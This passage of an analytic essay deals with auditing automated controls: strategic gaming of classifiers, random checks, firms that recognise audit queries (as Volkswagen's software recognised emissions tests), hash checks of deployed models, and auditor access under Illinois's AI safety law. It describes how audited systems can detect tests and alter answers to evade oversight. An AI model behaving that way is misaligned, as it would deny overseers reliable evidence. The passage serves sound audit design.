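This remedy would not work well for the deposit rule because evading the rule takes only an extra trip to the bank. To make splitting deposits more trouble than it is worth, the bank would have to set the threshold so low that it flagged a great many honest customers.

Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy "not a robust solution", since information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the extra prediction error when people have to guess the rule, and give a condition under which it is positive. One reason, given in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), is that keeping the rule secret gives its designer less control over how people respond. *Should Decision-Makers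 Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, and finds that secrecy can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* sets the weight on older rules. This factor is ten when *γ* = 0.9.

These are weak grounds for publishing a laundering threshold. The 2023 analysis relies on the two sides having partly shared interests, as a school and a good student do, but a bank and a launderer have none. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) also notes that the price of opacity can be negative, which means that secrecy can improve accuracy.

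The survey also describes work showing that the most accurate rule may need to include randomness. A bank could draw a new threshold for each deposit, say between $5,000 and $10,000, so that launderers could not find one fixed number to stay under. They could still safely make deposits below $5,000. An auditor could read the range and how thresholds are drawn from it, but would need repeated tests to check that the bank was following them.

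A better defence is to rely on inputs that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer could avoid detection by removing a link to malware, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

Random checks can deter lying even when an undetected lie would cost less than qualifying honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate his assets at a cost of 0.2, where the loan is worth 1. If the lender catches him lying, he loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, so he is 2 worse off than if he had not been caught. With a 5% chance of detection, lying costs him 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so he lies.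 With a 40% chance, it costs him 1.0 on average, so he earns the credential instead.

The break-even point is 20%, where the applicant loses 0.6 under either option. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that checking more than is needed to deter lying makes people worse off overall, because checks sometimes accuse honest applicants. The applicant's choice depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the loss, so a lender could also check less and punish more, but the people it wrongly accused would then suffer more.

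*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that when people must pass a threshold, the best policy is to check at random among those who pass, with exceptions for obvious liars and obviously truthful people. For the bank, this would mean investigating a random sample of the deposits its control did not flag. Checking 20% of the 98,840 unflagged deposits in the earlier example would take almost 20,000 investigations a month, so the bank would probably have to rely on a much lower rate and the threat of prosecution.

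### Tests that the firm recognises

Surprise checks work on audited firms unless the firms can recognise them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a firm that knows which questions come from the auditor and alters only those answers. They mention that a research collaboration with Meta was criticised after scientists found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference makes the results less useful, though it does not prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

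An auditor might look for altered answers by comparing the firm's answers with those a plausible model would give, based for example on a public set of loan decisions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the firm knows the basis for comparison. Some answers must look both fair and plausible to the auditor, who would otherwise have to conclude in advance that no plausible model is fair. A firm that knows which answers these are can give them.

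They therefore recommend that auditors collect their own labelled data and keep it private. The firm then has to guess which answers will look plausible. Its best strategy is to alter as few answers as possible, because the auditor will suspect manipulation if it gets too many of the auditor's cases wrong.

Private data help only to a limited extent. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues on employment records and photographs of celebrities, firms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap a firm could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests, recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Predicting who has a job is harder. Models make many mistakes at it even when the firm is honest, so a few altered answers don't stand out. Private data are probably more useful for testing a control against blatant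 requests for weapons instructions than against borderline cases, because an honest firm's system should make almost no mistakes on the blatant ones.

A written program can also detect a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

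Volkswagen's engineers had written this code, and the same inputs always produced the same result. The company didn't have to change the software after a test, so comparing it before and after would have revealed nothing. Someone could have found the deception by reading all the code and understanding its conditions, but not by running the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

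### Updates and the code in use

Reading a control's code shows an auditor how the control works only if the firm runs that code. The auditor can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. For practical purposes, any change to the file changes the hash. The auditor computes the hash of the reviewed program and compares it with the hash of the program on every server. At Knight Capital, this would have shown that one of eight servers was running different code. The hash does not cover settings and lists kept outside the program, so the auditor has to check those separately.

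The same method works for a classifier's weights, even though nobody can read them. It would prevent the undetected switch that Godinot and colleagues describe if the auditor can verify which file is handling customers' requests. A matching hash confirms only that the model is unchanged, so the auditor still needs other evidence that it is good.

Firms also have honest reasons to change a model, and an auditor who restarted after every update would never finish. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the firm tell the auditor which models it might adopt. The auditor then identifies either one candidate with the same approval gap as the current model ("weak" auditing) or all such candidates ("strong" auditing).

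For a finite list of candidates, the number of labelled cases that guarantees a successful weak audit grows in proportion to

(1/*ε*²) × ln(8*N*/*δ*),

where *N* is the number of candidates, *ε* the tolerated error in the gap, and *δ* the tolerated chance that the audit fails. Halving *ε* quadruples the number. With *δ* at 5%, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it by only about 60%. For infinite lists, Ajarra and Basu define a measure of capacity called the SP dimension, which counts only differences in how models can treat the two groups. Weak auditing is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. If the candidates can fit arbitrary answers on any number of cases, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible.

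An auditor could let a firm swap models that share an audited property. This could help an assessor under the EU AI Act, which does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. But the auditor would have to choose the property carefully, because models that share it can still behave differently. Two models with the same gap in approval rates between groups can approve different people. Similarly, two misuse classifiers could each miss 1% of test attacks, but one might miss only harmless attacks while the other misses every attack written in a particular cipher.

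Written rules become harder to check as they accumulate. Suppose one of a bank's rules exempts trusted accounts from alerts, and another makes an account trusted after 12 months without an alert. Each rule is easy to defend, but together they let a launderer open an account, avoid alerts for a year and then deposit any amount without triggering one. A rule set with 30 yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion possible combinations, which would take an auditor about 12 days to test at 1,000 a second. With 60 conditions, it would take more than 36 million years. Solvers like the one in Progent can check some such rule sets without trying every combination, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable.

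### Queries, weights and documents

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Run test sets, write attacks, search for attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Use that information to guide the search |
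| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate attacks, study the model's internal workings, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Find shortcuts in development, trace faults, choose better tests |

An auditor with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. If a chatbot refuses a request for a nerve agent recipe, the auditor can't tell whether a classifier blocked it or the model's own training did. A weak classifier could therefore look effective because the model rarely produces anything for it to catch, as happened with the attack detectors that protected an already resistant agent.

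Source code counts as outside-the-box access in this scheme. An auditor who has the code for a written rule can read its conditions directly, because the code is the control. A classifier's code shows how the developer trained and installed the model, but the model's decisions depend on its weights. White-box access lets the auditor attack a classifier more efficiently, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of fully explaining a large model's internal workings is still unsolved.

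Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely work under confidentiality agreements. These precedents make refusing all access hard to justify, although it is difficult to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

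### Illinois's yearly audits from 2028

Illinois has only partly settled how much access auditors get. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement.

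The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both describe the scope this way, while Skadden describes it more broadly as compliance with the Act's obligations. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the duty to report safety incidents is in another section.

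The developer writes the framework, so the audit mainly establishes whether the developer did what it promised. If it promises to run a classifier on every route to its model and to fix serious jailbreaks within a week, an auditor can check both. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" gives the auditor much less to check. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer uses outsiders to test its safeguards, but it doesn't set a failure rate or require any particular control.

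Under the Act, the company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The Act's audit provisions do not mention model weights or the right to send queries. If the company promises a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks in its framework, an auditor could reasonably argue that verifying it requires access to the system. The company could reply that "materials" means documents and offer its own test results. Documents such as code, settings and logs could answer most of an auditor's questions about a written limit on what an AI agent may do, but with documents alone, an auditor checking a classifier would have to rely on tests that the company chose and ran.

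Some provisions make the audit harder to game. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The report must assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. Casper and colleagues ask for this kind of disclosure because interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A company that has no audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

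The company chooses the auditor, and the Act does not require surprise tests or checks between the yearly audits. The auditor must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. But Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in early 2024, so the first auditors may have to develop many of their own methods.

To protect trade secrets and security, the Act also lets a company require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions are reasonable for weights and jailbreaks. But if they also prevented the auditor from keeping the private test questions and a hash of the model, next year's auditor could not repeat the same tests or tell whether the company had changed the model.
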